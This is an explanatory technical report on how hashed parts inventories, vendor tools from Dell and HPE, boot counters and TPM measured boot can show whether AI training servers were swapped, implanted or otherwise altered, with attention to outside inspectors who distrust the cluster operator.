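# Verifying that AI hardware is unaltered with hashed inventories and boot records

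## What counts as altered AI hardware, and who needs to detect it?

Hardware integrity verification means checking that a computer still contains the parts and low-level software it had at some earlier, trusted moment. Many buyers skip this check. Diamond, Grayson and colleagues (2022) noted in *Validating the Integrity of Computing Devices*, a practice guide from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology, that most organisations examine only the visible state of a machine and take its origin and internals on trust. Some server makers now record each machine's parts in a signed or hashed list before shipping it, as Dell does with its factory inventory, and the buyer compares the list with what arrives. Some designs also count how often a machine has powered on, and many machines keep a protected record of the software that ran during startup.

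AI has given these records a second possible use. Companies train the largest AI models on clusters of thousands of servers, and some researchers and officials want outsiders to be able to check claims about those clusters. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (O'Gara, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) argues that hardware is a promising place to check because chips, unlike data and algorithms, are physical objects that people can't simply copy and send around the world, and a few companies dominate the supply of advanced ones. An inspector who relies on a cluster's hardware needs to know that nobody has changed it since the last visit. Makers designed factory inventories mainly to detect changes between the factory and the buyer. It is far from obvious that the inventories can also detect changes made over months in a building that belongs to the party under inspection.

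### The parts of a training node

A training node is one server in a training cluster. The example node used from here on has two host processors, which run the operating system and send work to the other components. It has eight accelerators, which are chips built for the arithmetic of AI training, such as data-centre GPUs. Eight network cards connect the node to other nodes, and 32 memory modules hold the host processors' working data. In the example, all of these attach to a single circuit board, though real servers often use several.

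The board also carries a baseboard management controller (BMC), a small separate computer that monitors and controls the server even when the main processors are off. An administrator can use it remotely to restart the server, read its logs or install new firmware, the low-level software that a part stores and uses to start and run. The host processors, accelerators, network cards and management controller all depend on firmware. A memory module is simpler, though it typically carries a small chip that stores its model and serial number.

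That makes 52 parts, counting the board and the management controller separately. O'Gara and colleagues give the example of a leading developer using more than 100,000 accelerators for training. At eight to a node, 100,000 accelerators fill 12,500 nodes, which contain 650,000 parts. No inspection team could open and examine all of those on every visit, so most of the checking must be electronic.

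### Hashes, signatures and challenges

Electronic checking uses a few cryptographic tools. A hash is a short fixed-length value computed from data. If one bit of a firmware file changes, the hash changes, and nobody can feasibly construct a different file with the same hash. A digital signature is a value computed from data with a secret key. Only the holder of that key can produce the signature, but anyone with the matching public key can check it. A nonce is a random number sent with a question and used only once, so that a recorded answer to an old question cannot pass as an answer to a new one.

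Two roles go with these tools. The attester is the device whose state is in question. The verifier is the party that judges the evidence, or a program acting for that party. The verifier starts with a baseline, the trusted earlier record of what the device should contain, and the exchange then runs as follows:

1. The verifier picks a nonce *N* and sends it to the attester.
2. The attester gathers its measurements *M*, for example the hashes of its firmware, and signs *M* and *N* together with its secret key.
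3. The verifier checks the signature with the public key, confirms that *N* is the number it sent, and compares *M* with the baseline.

This exchange is called attestation. An altered machine can pass every check in step 3 if an attacker has copied the secret key or altered the code that gathers *M*. Attestation therefore depends on a component, called the root of trust, that has to behave correctly without anything else in the machine checking it. Diamond and colleagues describe a hardware root of trust as a set of "highly reliable" components on which the system's trust model rests. Engineers can give good reasons for assuming that these components are reliable, but attestation itself cannot test that assumption.

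### Four ways to alter a node

Working servers change routinely as technicians replace failed memory modules and administrators install new firmware. Either change makes the node differ from its baseline, just as an attack would. Diamond and colleagues therefore wanted buyers to be able to tell whether anyone had "unexpectedly altered" a machine. On that reading, a node is altered if it differs from its baseline in a way that no authorised change explains. The definition doesn't specify who authorises changes, which is a problem when the operator is the suspect.

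Changing firmware is often the easiest way to alter AI hardware. The attacker leaves every part in place and overwrites the software on one of them, perhaps to add a hidden login to the management controller. This may take only network access and a stolen password. Someone looking inside the chassis would see nothing unusual, and the parts and serial numbers would still match the inventory. A hash of the firmware would no longer match the recorded one, provided that something other than the altered firmware computes it.

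Swapping a part leaves the count at 52 but changes the identity of one item. Ordinary crime can lead to a swap as easily as espionage can. A dishonest handler might steal one of the eight accelerators and leave a broken or counterfeit one in its slot. An inventory of serial numbers catches the swap unless the attacker copies the old serial number onto the new part, so the strength of the check depends on how hard the identifier is to copy.

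An added part may not show up in a fresh inventory. If someone plugs in a ninth network card to give the node a connection its owner never declared, the card normally identifies itself to the host processors and appears in the list. But a small device placed on the wires between two chips to read or inject signals need not identify itself. An inventory built from the parts' own reports would not include it, and finding it would take a physical examination.

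A change inside a chip is even harder to find. In *Stealthy Dopant-Level Hardware Trojans* (2013), Georg Becker and colleagues took a design based on Intel's random number generator and made its output far easier to guess by changing only the doping, the chemical treatment that sets how a transistor behaves. The wiring would look the same under optical inspection, and the generator would still pass its built-in self-test. A chip altered this way can keep its label, serial number and firmware, so every inventory entry still matches. If the chip was altered in the factory, the baseline also describes the altered chip. Few attackers have the access or equipment to do this, but some states do, and O'Gara and colleagues think that hardware for verifying AI development may have to resist attackers up to the level of states.

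### Interdiction

Interdiction means intercepting equipment in transit to alter it before it reaches the buyer. In a June 2010 newsletter, published in Glenn Greenwald's *No Place to Hide* (2014), a manager at the US National Security Agency (NSA) described how the agency routinely did this. Staff diverted shipments of servers, routers and other network equipment to a secret location, installed "beacon implants" in the devices, repackaged them and sent them on to their original destination. One implant contacted the agency several months after it was installed. A photograph released with the newsletter shows staff opening a box with a Cisco logo.

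An implant can be altered firmware or an added part. A catalogue of NSA tools that *Der Spiegel* published in December 2013 listed both kinds for Dell's PowerEdge servers. One tool was installed in the firmware that starts the machine, and another used a small added piece of hardware. Checking a server against a factory inventory of parts and serial numbers could not have detected the firmware tool, and would have detected the added hardware only if it showed up as a part.

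### Who is checking, and whom they distrust

A buyer trusts the maker but distrusts the carrier and anyone else who handles the machine between the factory and the loading dock. In the approach that Diamond and colleagues built and tested, first on laptops and then on servers, the maker stores a record in each device that ties the device's attributes to its identity. The buyer checks that the record is authentic and compares it with the device before using it. The buyer has an advantage because the interceptor has the machine for a limited time, has to return it looking untouched, and lacks the maker's signing key. No one should have opened the machine in transit, so almost any difference is suspicious.

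An operator, the company that runs the cluster, has to detect changes made by intruders and insiders. Intruders come in over the network and mostly change firmware. Insiders, such as technicians with physical access, can also swap or add parts. The operator has to keep checking for as long as the machines run. Diamond and colleagues added a monitoring system in their server tests to flag unauthorised component swaps and firmware changes. Legitimate repairs complicate the comparison with the baseline, but the operator owns the building and decides who may enter it. It can also keep the baseline on a separate system and ensure that the technician who replaces a part doesn't edit the record.

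An outside inspector distrusts the operator. The inspector might be an export-control official, or might work for a foreign government under one of the proposed agreements on AI development. O'Gara and colleagues explain that the operator's word is not enough in such cases because organisations that suspect their competitors of breaking the rules may race ahead for fear of falling behind. They say that evidence outsiders can check for themselves would ease that fear.

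This is the hardest of the three cases, because the suspect has the machine, the passwords and the maintenance log.

An operator that has the machines can keep a node in a laboratory for months and ruin several others while learning how to alter one cleanly. It can also show the inspector one machine and use another. *Pass the Chip Security Act*, an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, discusses a chip-smuggling case in which the defendants allegedly staged dummy servers and moved labels to get around export law. If the allegation is true, counting the servers and reading their labels would not have exposed the deception.

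The passwords give the operator control over the software that collects the evidence. One example of such software is Fleet Intelligence, a monitoring tool from the chip designer Nvidia. On 30 November 2026 Nvidia announced that it would require the tool at neoclouds (companies that rent out computing power for AI) outside the United States. According to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*, the requirement is meant to verify the identity and location of accelerators during inspections by the Bureau of Industry and Security, the US export-control agency. Nvidia also plans physical inspections after delivery. According to TecnoAndroid's *Nvidia Fleet Intelligence obbligatorio per i neocloud esteri* (2026), the tool uses a program that runs on the customer's own servers and sends readings to Nvidia. It supports three generations of accelerator,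 but offers cryptographic attestation only on the newer two, Blackwell and Vera Rubin. On the older Hopper generation, the evidence comes from software on a machine that the customer administers, so a dishonest customer could presumably falsify it.

The maintenance log may be the worst of the three. Suppose the baseline lists one accelerator and the node now reports another. The operator explains that the first one failed in March and cites a log entry that the operator wrote. A cluster of 650,000 parts will have many true entries of this kind, and a false one only needs to resemble them. The inspector cannot demand to see everything, because operators have trade secrets to protect and O'Gara and colleagues include privacy among the requirements for any such scheme.

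The inspector has to rely on evidence that the operator cannot produce or edit alone. One source is the secret key inside an accelerator, which the operator does not learn just by owning the hardware. Another is a baseline that the inspector took away after the last audit, which the operator cannot rewrite.

### What the law asks for

US law has begun to call for evidence about AI hardware, mostly in general terms. The defence authorization act for fiscal year 2026 became law on 18 December 2025, according to the White House's *Congressional Bill S. 1071 Signed into Law* (2025). Section 1513, reproduced in AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1513* (2025), requires the Secretary of Defense to write a security framework for the AI systems the department acquires, and to make contractors follow it. The framework must cover counterfeit parts and adversarial tampering, but the section does not prescribe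 an inventory or any form of attestation. Its definition of the covered technology names code, model weights and data, but includes hardware only through the phrase "all associated components". The Secretary had to give Congress a progress update by mid-June 2026. The framework should also build on existing schemes where feasible, including the department's cybersecurity certification for contractors. The department has since suspended the second phase of that certification, which was due in November, while it reviews the program, as SecurityInfoWatch reported in *DoD Suspends CMMC Phase II Requirements as Reform Task Force Reviews Program* (2026).

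The Chip Security Act, a bill before Congress, targets smuggling but comes closer to the outside inspector's problem. Exporters of advanced AI chips would have to adopt security mechanisms, which could include on-site audits, legal attestations or location trackers, according to the Congressional Budget Office's *H.R. 3447, Chip Security Act* (2026). A version from June 2026, Huizenga's *Amendment to Rules Comm. Print 119–33* (2026), also accepts periodic inventories at the buyer's site. The text as introduced, the Office of Rep. Huizenga's *Chip Security Act* (2025), would have required export licence holders to report credible information about tampering, but the June version only allows the Commerce Department to include tampering in a reporting rule. The June version also exempts chips inside the United States, so it would require nothing of a training cluster there. By 4 December 2026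 congressional leaders had agreed to attach the bill to the next defence act with few changes, as Eastland reported in *US Congress moves closer to tougher curbs on Nvidia, chip sales*, but Congress had not yet passed that act.

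## How does a hashed parts inventory reveal a swapped component?

A hashed parts inventory is a list of a machine's parts with a hash computed from the list. The maker computes the hash before shipping and the buyer computes it again on arrival. If the two values differ, something on the list has changed.

Suppose a thief replaces one accelerator in the example node with another of the same model during transit. Only one serial number is different, and the inventory has to make that difference noticeable to the buyer.

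### From a parts list to a single value

The maker first runs a program on the finished node to collect a record of each part. A record might hold the part's slot, model and serial number. The program mostly reads these from the parts themselves.

The program then writes the records in a fixed order and format, because any change to the text changes the hash. If the factory's program writes serial numbers in capitals and the buyer's program uses lower case, the hashes will differ even though nobody touched the node. The fields also need clear boundaries, or model A1 with serial number 23 would give the same text as model A12 with serial number 3. The designer has to leave out anything that changes by itself, such as a temperature reading.

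The format also determines which changes alter the hash. If the program lists the accelerators by slot, the hash changes when a technician switches two of them between slots, but if it leaves out the slots and sorts by serial number, the hash stays the same. A buyer worried only about theft might prefer to sort by serial number, since that raises fewer false alarms.

Here are three of the 52 records, listed by slot, with invented model and serial numbers:

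| Slot | Model | Serial number at the factory | Serial number on arrival |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerator 5 | X100 | 700415 | 700415 |
| Accelerator 6 | X100 | 700416 | 700982 |
| Accelerator 7 | X100 | 700417 | 700417 |

Call the factory records *r*₁ to *r*₅₂. The program joins them end to end into a list *L* and computes

*h* = *H*(*L*) = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *r*₂ ‖ … ‖ *r*₅₂)

where *H* is the hash function and ‖ means "followed by". With SHA-256, a widely used hash function, *h* is 32 bytes long however many parts the list contains. On arrival the buyer's program collects the records again, joins them into a new list *L*′ and computes *h*′. Only three digits have changed, but about half the bits of *h*′ differ from those of *h*. Had the two hashes matched, the buyer could have concluded that the lists were identical.

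This check depends on the buyer having the true *h*. If the maker just stores *h* on the node, the thief can fit the new accelerator, compute *h*′ and write it over *h*. The maker can guard against this by sending *h* to the buyer separately or by signing it. The thief can still overwrite a signed value, but can't produce the maker's signature on a new one.

The signed record should also name the machine it belongs to. Otherwise a thief could keep that machine and deliver a different one with its own valid record, and the parts would match that record.

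### Finding out which part changed

A buyer who has just *h* and *h*′ can tell only that the lists differ, not how large the change was or where it occurred. The buyer can't distinguish a stolen accelerator from a replaced memory module or a stray space in the text.

The simplest remedy is for the maker to sign the list *L* and ship it with the signature. Signature schemes normally hash the list and sign the hash, so this method still uses a hash. The buyer checks the signature and compares the lists line by line. In the example, 51 records match and the record for accelerator 6 doesn't.

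The signed lists need little storage. At 60 bytes per record, the list for one node takes about 3 kilobytes, and the lists for all 12,500 nodes of the example cluster take about 39 megabytes. The drawback is that anyone who checks a signed list sees all of it.

A tree of hashes, often called a Merkle tree after the computer scientist Ralph Merkle, can locate a change without revealing every record. Take just the eight accelerators. The maker hashes each record separately to get *a*₁ to *a*₈, then hashes the results in pairs until one value is left:

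- *b*₁ = *H*(*a*₁ ‖ *a*₂), *b*₂ = *H*(*a*₃ ‖ *a*₄), *b*₃ = *H*(*a*₅ ‖ *a*₆), *b*₄ = *H*(*a*₇ ‖ *a*₈)
- *c*₁ = *H*(*b*₁ ‖ *b*₂), *c*₂ = *H*(*b*₃ ‖ *b*₄)
- root = *H*(*c*₁ ‖ *c*₂)

Swapping accelerator 6 changes *a*₆, and therefore *b*₃, *c*₂ and the root, but no other hash. Someone who has both the old tree and the new one can find the swapped part by comparing them from the root down. *c*₁ matches but *c*₂ doesn't, so the change is among accelerators 5 to 8. *b*₄ matches but *b*₃ doesn't, which leaves accelerators 5 and 6. *a*₅ matches, so the changed part is number 6. The search takes three steps for eight parts and one more each time the number of parts doubles, so 20 steps are enough for the 650,000 parts of the whole cluster.

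The tree also lets a person who has only the root check a single record. To show that accelerator 6 was in the original inventory, its owner hands over *r*₆ with *a*₅, *b*₄ and *c*₁. The checker hashes *r*₆ to get *a*₆, combines that with *a*₅ to get *b*₃, and continues up to the root. For one part in the full cluster, the owner would supply 20 hashes, or 640 bytes. To keep the other records hidden, the maker should add a long random number to each record before hashing it. Otherwise someone could find a six-digit serial number by trying all million possible values, which a computer can hash in about a second.

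Keeping only the root could suit an outside inspector, who could leave an audit with 32 bytes and no list of the operator's equipment. The operator could not later present an altered tree as the old one, because its root would be different. But the operator could refuse to present the old tree or say it was lost. The inspector would then know that something had changed, but not what.

### Dell's filings of 2012 and 2014

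In January 2012, Dell's engineers applied for a patent on a parts database inside a server's BIOS, the firmware that the host processors run first when the machine starts. *Methods And Systems For Information Assurance And Supply Chain Security* (Jaber, Khatri and Holmberg, 2013) describes how the maker would list approved components in the database before shipping, including drivers and applications as well as physical parts. An entry could contain a component's hash or digital signature.

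A BIOS program called a security agent would apply a policy to each component. By default, it would let every component run and log which ones ran, whether they were signed, and by whom. The customer could later tighten the policy by naming components that must not run, or by trusting a component only if it had not been modified since the machine was first set up. The agent would keep logging from the time the machine left the factory until it reached the customer, who would then check the log for anything unexpected.

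In the example, the thief's accelerator would first appear in the log at the next start-up. If the thief never switched the node on, that would be the buyer's first start-up.

Jaber and colleagues would protect the log by encrypting it with a public key that the customer supplies. Only the customer could then read the log, but the encryption wouldn't show who wrote it. A public key is not secret, and an interceptor who has it can encrypt false entries just as the agent does. The agent is also part of the firmware that an interceptor might replace.

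A second patent, filed in July 2014 and granted in January 2018, uses a signed snapshot instead of the running log. Gillespie, Hudgins and Smith (2018), in *Systems and methods for detecting hardware tampering of information handling system hardware*, call the snapshot a hardware profile. It contains identifiers that would be hard for an interceptor to imitate, such as the machine's service tag, the serial numbers of its memory modules and the addresses of its network cards. Once the machine is complete, the BIOS collects the profile, the maker signs it with a private key, and the BIOS stores the result.

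The customer starts the machine in a verification mode before changing anything on it. In one version this happens automatically at the first start after delivery and never again. The check then goes as follows:

1. The BIOS builds a new profile from the parts it finds and compares it with the stored one.
2. The BIOS checks the maker's signature on the stored profile.
3. The customer copies the stored profile to a different computer and checks the signature again there.
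4. The customer compares an identifier in the profile, such as the service tag, with what they already know about the machine they ordered.

Gillespie and colleagues added the third step because an interceptor could have rewritten the BIOS to skip the check. The fourth step catches a valid profile copied from another machine. A rewritten BIOS could still defeat these steps, because the separate computer checks the stored profile but the suspect machine's BIOS builds the new one. That BIOS could leave the genuine profile in place and falsely report that the parts match it. The customer would then find a valid signature and the right service tag even though the accelerator had been stolen.

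The most unusual idea in the filing is that the profile can include acceptable ranges for a part's voltage or resistance, on the theory that an imitation part may carry the right identifier but behave differently as a circuit. The check raises an alert if a value has moved further than manufacturing and operating tolerances allow. The checker needs the actual numbers rather than a single hash, because readings of 1.02 and 1.03 volts produce completely different hashes.

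It isn't clear how well this would work, and Gillespie and colleagues report no measurements. A crude imitation might well fall outside the range, but the thief in the example fitted a genuine accelerator of the same model, and two accelerators of the same model could easily have similar electrical values. Widening the range to allow for heat and ageing would weaken the test further.

The engineers also note that customers could make their own profile after setting up a machine and use it to check for later tampering. This would move the baseline from the factory to the data centre and let whoever runs the machine decide what the baseline contains.

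### HPE's Server Configuration Lock

HPE, one of the largest server makers, offers a similar feature called Server Configuration Lock under a paid licence. It records a server's configuration and compares the record with what the server finds each time it starts. According to HPE's *Compute Security Reference Guide* (2024), customers can use the feature either just while a server is in transit or permanently.

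The guide lists what the lock monitors:

- memory modules
- processors
- PCIe devices
- security settings
- firmware revisions
- failed attempts to enter the lock's password

Accelerators and network cards usually attach to the host processors through PCIe, the standard connection, so the list covers nearly all of the example node. It does not specify whether the lock detects the replacement of one card with another of the same model, which the thief's swap depends on. Hitachi Vantara's *Hitachi Advanced Server HA800 G6 Series Compute Security Reference Guide* (2025) gives the same list for machines with iLO 7, the management controller in HPE's newest server series, Gen12.

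The owner can reduce that coverage. The *UEFI System Utilities User Guide* for Gen12 servers (HPE, 2026) describes a set-up screen with six tick boxes for excluding the system board, memory modules, processors, PCIe slots, security configuration or firmware revisions. (The 2024 list doesn't mention the system board, but an option to exclude it implies that the lock otherwise covers it.) The owner then generates what HPE calls a digital fingerprint. If the owner has excluded the PCIe slots, somebody could presumably replace all eight accelerators without raising an alert, so anyone who relies on the lock has to know which boxes the owner ticked.

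HPE describes the fingerprint as a log file in the server's TPM, a security chip, or in other memory that survives a power cut. The server counts the issues it detects and records each configuration change in a management log. That would be hard with one hash for the whole machine, so the file probably holds separate entries. The guide calls the file "securely stored" but doesn't explain what stops an interceptor from rewriting it on a server without a suitable TPM.

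HPE's pages differ on what happens when the lock finds a change. The product page describes "an alert" at start-up. *A secure supply chain*, an HPE marketing post, calls the altered server "unbootable" but adds that an administrator can enter the lock's password to continue. In the 2024 guide, the administrator also enters the password before start-up continues.

The Gen12 manual lists "Halt on Server Configuration Lock failure detection" as one of the lock's three settings, which the owner can switch on or off. *Configuring server lock settings*, a page of HPE's online documentation, describes the same option. A mismatch therefore stops the start-up only if this setting is on. If it is off, the server presumably records the change, shows an alert and continues starting up. The manual doesn't give the default.

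The password matters most during shipping. For servers in its Trusted Supply Chain programme, HPE switches the lock on at the factory, chooses the password and sends it to the customer securely. The customer enters it when first starting the server, to take it out of its "in-transit" state. HPE deliberately provides no way to reset or bypass a lost password. An interceptor without the password can still swap a part, but can't approve the change and set the lock again. A customer can also give the password to a reseller, who unlocks the server, adds equipment and locks it again, but the customer must then trust the reseller as much as HPE.

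The lock compares configurations only at start-up, so it can't detect a change while the server is off or already running. A training node that runs for three months without a restart goes unchecked for that whole time. HPE offers a chassis switch that partly covers this gap by having the management controller log an event whenever someone removes the lid, even if the server is off. Neither the lock nor the switch would necessarily detect a small implant on the wires between two chips, though installing one would normally require opening the lid.

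The lock detects changes to a server's composition but doesn't prevent them, so HPE's advertised claim that it "essentially prevents all tampering" is too strong even for shipping. The lock offers little assurance when the operator is the suspect, because the operator knows the password and could replace an accelerator, generate a new fingerprint and show an inspector a server with no outstanding alerts.

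### Dell's Secured Component Verification

Dell controls the baseline in its Secured Component Verification (SCV) product. SCV uses a factory list that Dell signs, as in the 2014 filing, but stores it in the management controller instead of the BIOS. The customer downloads the comparison program, which doesn't ship with the server.

The most detailed outside account is *Secured Component Verification* (2021), a review by NCC Group, a security consultancy that Dell hired. At the factory, a program runs on the finished server and gathers identifying details of its parts. The server sends the list to Dell's signing service, which keeps its keys in tamper-resistant hardware. The service returns a signed inventory certificate, and the program stores it in the management controller, which Dell calls iDRAC. Dell runs the whole check again before the server leaves.

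The customer does the following on delivery:

1. Start the server over the network from a copy of an operating system that the customer already trusts. Dell ships servers set up to start this way.
2. Download Dell's signed checking program from its website and run it.
3. The program fetches the inventory certificate from the management controller and validates it.
4. The program challenges the management controller to prove that it has a particular secret key.
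5. The program collects a new list of parts, compares it with the certificate and reports every mismatch as a failure.

The key in step 4 ties the certificate to one machine. Dell gives each controller its own secret key and puts the matching public key in the inventory certificate, so only that controller can answer the test correctly. An interceptor who copies a valid certificate onto another server will fail. In the 2014 design, the customer had to check the match by comparing service tags by eye.

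In the example, the checking program would find serial number 700982 where the certificate lists 700416, and would report that accelerator 6 failed the check. Neither the thief nor the operator can produce a matching certificate without Dell's signing key, so this is a better starting point than HPE's lock for anyone who distrusts the operator. However, an honest repair also creates a mismatch that the operator can't clear alone, and resolving it requires another kind of certificate.

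### What NCC Group examined

In February 2021, NCC Group reviewed how well SCV assures a customer that a server still has the parts it left the factory with. The review covered Dell's 14th and 15th generations of servers, and the report is dated 30 April. Dell provided documentation, source code, a workshop with its engineers and network access to a running server. The consultants assumed an attacker who has the server temporarily during transport.

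The review left out two ways to defeat the scheme before the server ships. An attacker could compromise Dell's factory systems and put a false list into a properly signed certificate, or tamper with components before they reach Dell, in which case the inventory would record them as normal parts. The review also left out shipping precautions, such as sealed containers and GPS tracking, that would make interception harder.

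NCC Group thought that SCV gives strong guarantees about the identity of the system and of "certain vital components". It listed replacing PCIe devices, which would include swapping an accelerator, among the attacks that threaten a server without such a defence. But Dell paid for the review, and the public report is a summary for which NCC Group does not claim complete coverage. The report describes no attempt to tamper physically with a server, although physical interception was the threat in question.

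Much of the report deals with the management controller, because SCV relies on it to identify the parts present. An attacker who controlled it could make it return whatever list the certificate contains. NCC Group describes several defences. When the controller starts, code that nobody can rewrite checks the signature on the first piece of firmware, and each piece then checks the next. The controller refuses old firmware versions, even validly signed ones, so an attacker can't bring back a bug that Dell has fixed. Newer versions also keep checking their files while running, which helps against a device that supplies good firmware during the check and bad firmware afterwards.

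The controller's settings are stored in a separate area of its memory, and an interceptor might have changed them. The consultants therefore advised customers to reset the controller before running SCV. They also advised customers to wipe the boot drive and reinstall the operating system. A customer who skips these steps gets a weaker check than the one NCC Group assessed.

For AI hardware, the most important limit of the SCV inventory is that it has "no challenge response protocol intrinsic to it". The checking program challenges the management controller but not the parts on the list. In 2021, only the controller and the TPM in these servers could answer a challenge remotely, and only the controller had its identity certificate in the inventory. The inventory listed every other part only by identifiers that the controller had read and passed on.

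NCC Group defended having the program confirm that the controller is genuine before relying on its reports. This order is sensible, but a genuine controller can only pass on accurately the data it receives from accelerator 6. It cannot check whether that data is correct. If the thief has copied the old serial number onto the replacement, the controller reads 700416 and the inventory matches.

Dell could not fix this alone, because most component makers had not yet built in a way to authenticate their parts. NCC Group expected SCV to provide more assurance as they did so. Some now have, and in September 2026 HPE described Gen12 servers that authenticate network adapters, storage controllers, directly attached drives, power supplies and riser cards. A setting determines how the server responds when a part fails authentication. HPE's examples did not include accelerators.

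## What do boot counters and boot measurements add to the inventory?

A parts inventory compares a machine at two moments, usually at the factory and on arrival, but doesn't record what happened in between. Suppose an interceptor takes the example node off a truck, starts it, copies a secret key from its storage, shuts it down and sends it on. Every part would still be in place and every serial number would match, so the inventory check would pass. The interceptor could also temporarily install altered firmware, use it to read data that the normal firmware protects, and then restore the original.

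Boot counters and boot measurements partly close this gap. A boot counter shows how many times the machine has started, and boot measurements show which software ran at the latest start.

### A counter that only goes up

The memory maker Micron filed a patent application for a counter of this kind in April 2018. *Secure Distribution of Secret Key Using a Monotonic Counter* (Mondello and Troia, 2019) describes a device that leaves the factory with a secret key stored in it. The buyer wants to know that nobody read the key in transit.

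The device has a counter that can go up but not down, kept in memory that survives a power cut. A circuit monitors the supply voltage and adds one whenever the voltage rises past a threshold, which happens at each power-on. The device also adds one whenever someone sends it the command to read the key. The check works as follows:

1. The sender reads the counter after the last factory test and transmits the value to the buyer electronically, separately from the shipment.
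2. The buyer switches the device on and reads the counter before doing anything else.
3. The buyer subtracts their own power-ons and key reads from the reading. The result should equal the value that the sender transmitted.

Suppose the counter is at 41 when the device ships. The buyer's first power-on should bring it to 42. If the buyer finds 44, two more than expected, someone had already either started the device twice or started it once and tried to read the key once. A single counter can't distinguish these cases, but both involve at least one start, because a device without power can't respond to a command. Separate counters for power-ons and key reads would distinguish them. In one of the filing's examples, the power-on counter is at 30 after factory testing and the key-read counter is at 25.

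The maker can also set a ceiling, which in the same example is 35 key reads. That leaves the customer ten reads before the device permanently stops releasing the key. If there is a mismatch, Mondello and Troia advise the buyer to discard the device and tell the sender.

The transmitted value must arrive unaltered, though it doesn't have to be secret. The sender can sign the message to prevent an interceptor from changing 41 to 43, which would make the buyer expect 44. The buyer also needs some assurance that the counter is the original one, since an interceptor might otherwise install a new chip with its counter set to 41.

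A wrong count doesn't show who started the machine or why. A customs officer might have switched it on, or a reseller might have tested it. A correct count doesn't rule out tampering either, because a thief who swaps accelerator 6 with the power off leaves the counter at 41.

The counter's location also matters, because an interceptor can open the lid, clip a programming tool onto the chip that stores the firmware and write new firmware without starting the machine. A counter elsewhere on the board might miss this, but one inside that chip would go up when the tool supplied power. Mondello and Troia list a similar use, detecting that someone has removed a component from its board and run it elsewhere.

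### Measured boot

The count of 44 doesn't show what software ran during the extra starts. Measured boot records the software that runs at each start. Each stage of the start-up hashes the next stage's code and stores the hash in the TPM before running that code.

The TPM keeps these hashes in special registers. Software can't simply write a value into one of them. As Chevalier, Cristalli and colleagues (2019), in *BootKeeper*, explain, the only operation available is to "extend" a register with a new measurement *m*:

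*r*(new) = *H*(*r*(old) ‖ *m*)

Take a start-up with three stages, A, B and C, and a register that begins at zero. A hashes B to get *m*₁, extends the register and runs B. B then hashes C to get *m*₂, extends the register again and runs C:

- *r*₀ = 0
- *r*₁ = *H*(*r*₀ ‖ *m*₁)
- *r*₂ = *H*(*r*₁ ‖ *m*₂)

If an attacker has altered C, B hashes the altered version and gets a different measurement, so the register ends at a value other than *r*₂. The hash of the altered C is already in the register when C starts running. C can add more measurements, but it can't feasibly find one that brings the register back to *r*₂, because in practice only the same measurements in the same order produce that value.

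If a single register value doesn't match, it doesn't show what changed, and the same is true of a single hash for a whole inventory. The solution is again to keep a list, in this case an event log that records every measurement and the register it went into, according to the *Overview of TCG Technologies for Device Identification and Attestation* (2024), a guide from the Trusted Computing Group, the industry body that writes the TPM standard. An entry may also include a hint, such as the version of the boot loader.

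The log needs no special protection because an edited log won't reproduce the register value. To check the log, the verifier starts from zero, applies the formula to each entry in turn and confirms that the result equals the register value. The verifier then compares the individual hashes with the baseline to find which stage differs.

All of this depends on stage A, because nothing measures A before it runs. If an attacker can rewrite A, the altered code can send the TPM the hash of the genuine firmware while running something else. Chevalier and colleagues describe an earlier attack that did this with a 51-byte patch. The attack was easier because some makers left the first code out of the measurements. Intel and HP have since built machines in which the hardware protects the first code from changes, although researchers have found attacks on Intel's version too. BootKeeper examines a firmware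 image before anyone installs it and checks, among other things, that the measuring code covers all the code that could run.

### What the registers cover

Separate registers hold measurements of different parts of the start-up, so that a change to one part doesn't disturb the rest. TianoCore's *TCG Trusted Boot Chain in EDK II*, documentation from an open-source firmware project, lists the first eight:

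| Register | What it covers | Kind |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Main firmware (BIOS) and its built-in drivers | Firmware code |
| 1 | Settings and description of the host machine | Configuration |
| 2 | Further drivers and programs that the firmware loads | Firmware code |
| 3 | Settings and data for those drivers and programs | Configuration |
| 4 | Code that starts the operating system, and attempts to start it | Boot code |
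| 5 | Settings for that code, and the disk's partition table | Configuration |
| 6 | Whatever the machine's manufacturer chooses | Varies |
| 7 | Rules about which signed software may start | Configuration |

A buyer worried about rewritten firmware would look first at registers 0 and 2. Register 1 covers the description of the hardware, but it may not reveal a swapped part. TianoCore's *Checklist for Platform Developers* tells firmware writers to measure the machine's hardware description table only "after filtering changeable data or instance data". Serial numbers are presumably instance data, because they differ between otherwise identical machines. If the firmware follows this advice, register 1 would have the same value before and after the thief swaps accelerator 6 for another of the same model.

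The filtering keeps each node's serial numbers out of the hash, so an administrator can compare thousands of identical nodes with one expected value. The inventory is useful for the details that the registers leave out.

*Host Platform Configuration PCR 1 Interpretation Guide*, a help page from the computing company ZEDEDA, warns that some makers record only part of what the standard lists for register 1. The guide also says that the cause of a change can be hard to identify without the event logs from before and after it. A verifier who keeps only the register values from the last audit could therefore be unable to explain a mismatch.

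These registers mainly hold measurements of software that the host processors run. The Trusted Computing Group says that a server contains many other independent computers, including graphics accelerators and management controllers, and that each may have its own root of trust. The TPM's registers may therefore contain nothing about the firmware running inside the eight accelerators, and evidence about that firmware has to come from the accelerators.

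### Signed reports and their counts

A verifier elsewhere obtains the register values through attestation, in a report that the TPM signs. The Trusted Computing Group's *Trusted Platform Module Library Part 1* (2019) sets out the contents, which include:

- a fixed marker at the beginning
- the verifier's nonce
- a clock value, a reset count and a restart count
- the version of the TPM's own firmware
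- the evidence requested, in this case about the registers

The marker prevents someone with access to the machine from writing a false report and having the TPM sign it as ordinary data. A key restricted to signing reports won't sign outside data that begins with the marker.

The counts are included because the registers start over at every boot. In the specification's example, a machine reports a trusted state, moves to an untrusted state, carries out a transaction, restarts, and reports a trusted state again. Both reports are genuine, and the registers alone don't show what happened in between. The reset count reveals the restart because it goes up by one each time the TPM starts afresh. The restart count covers lesser interruptions, such as waking from sleep, and returns to zero at each full reset.

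A verifier who collects a report at every start should see consecutive reset counts. If one report shows 41 and the next shows 43, the report for start 42 is missing. The specification lists a similar use, stamping event logs with the boot count so that nobody can delete the log of one start unnoticed. A gap identifies the start that needs explaining, though it doesn't prove that anyone altered the machine.

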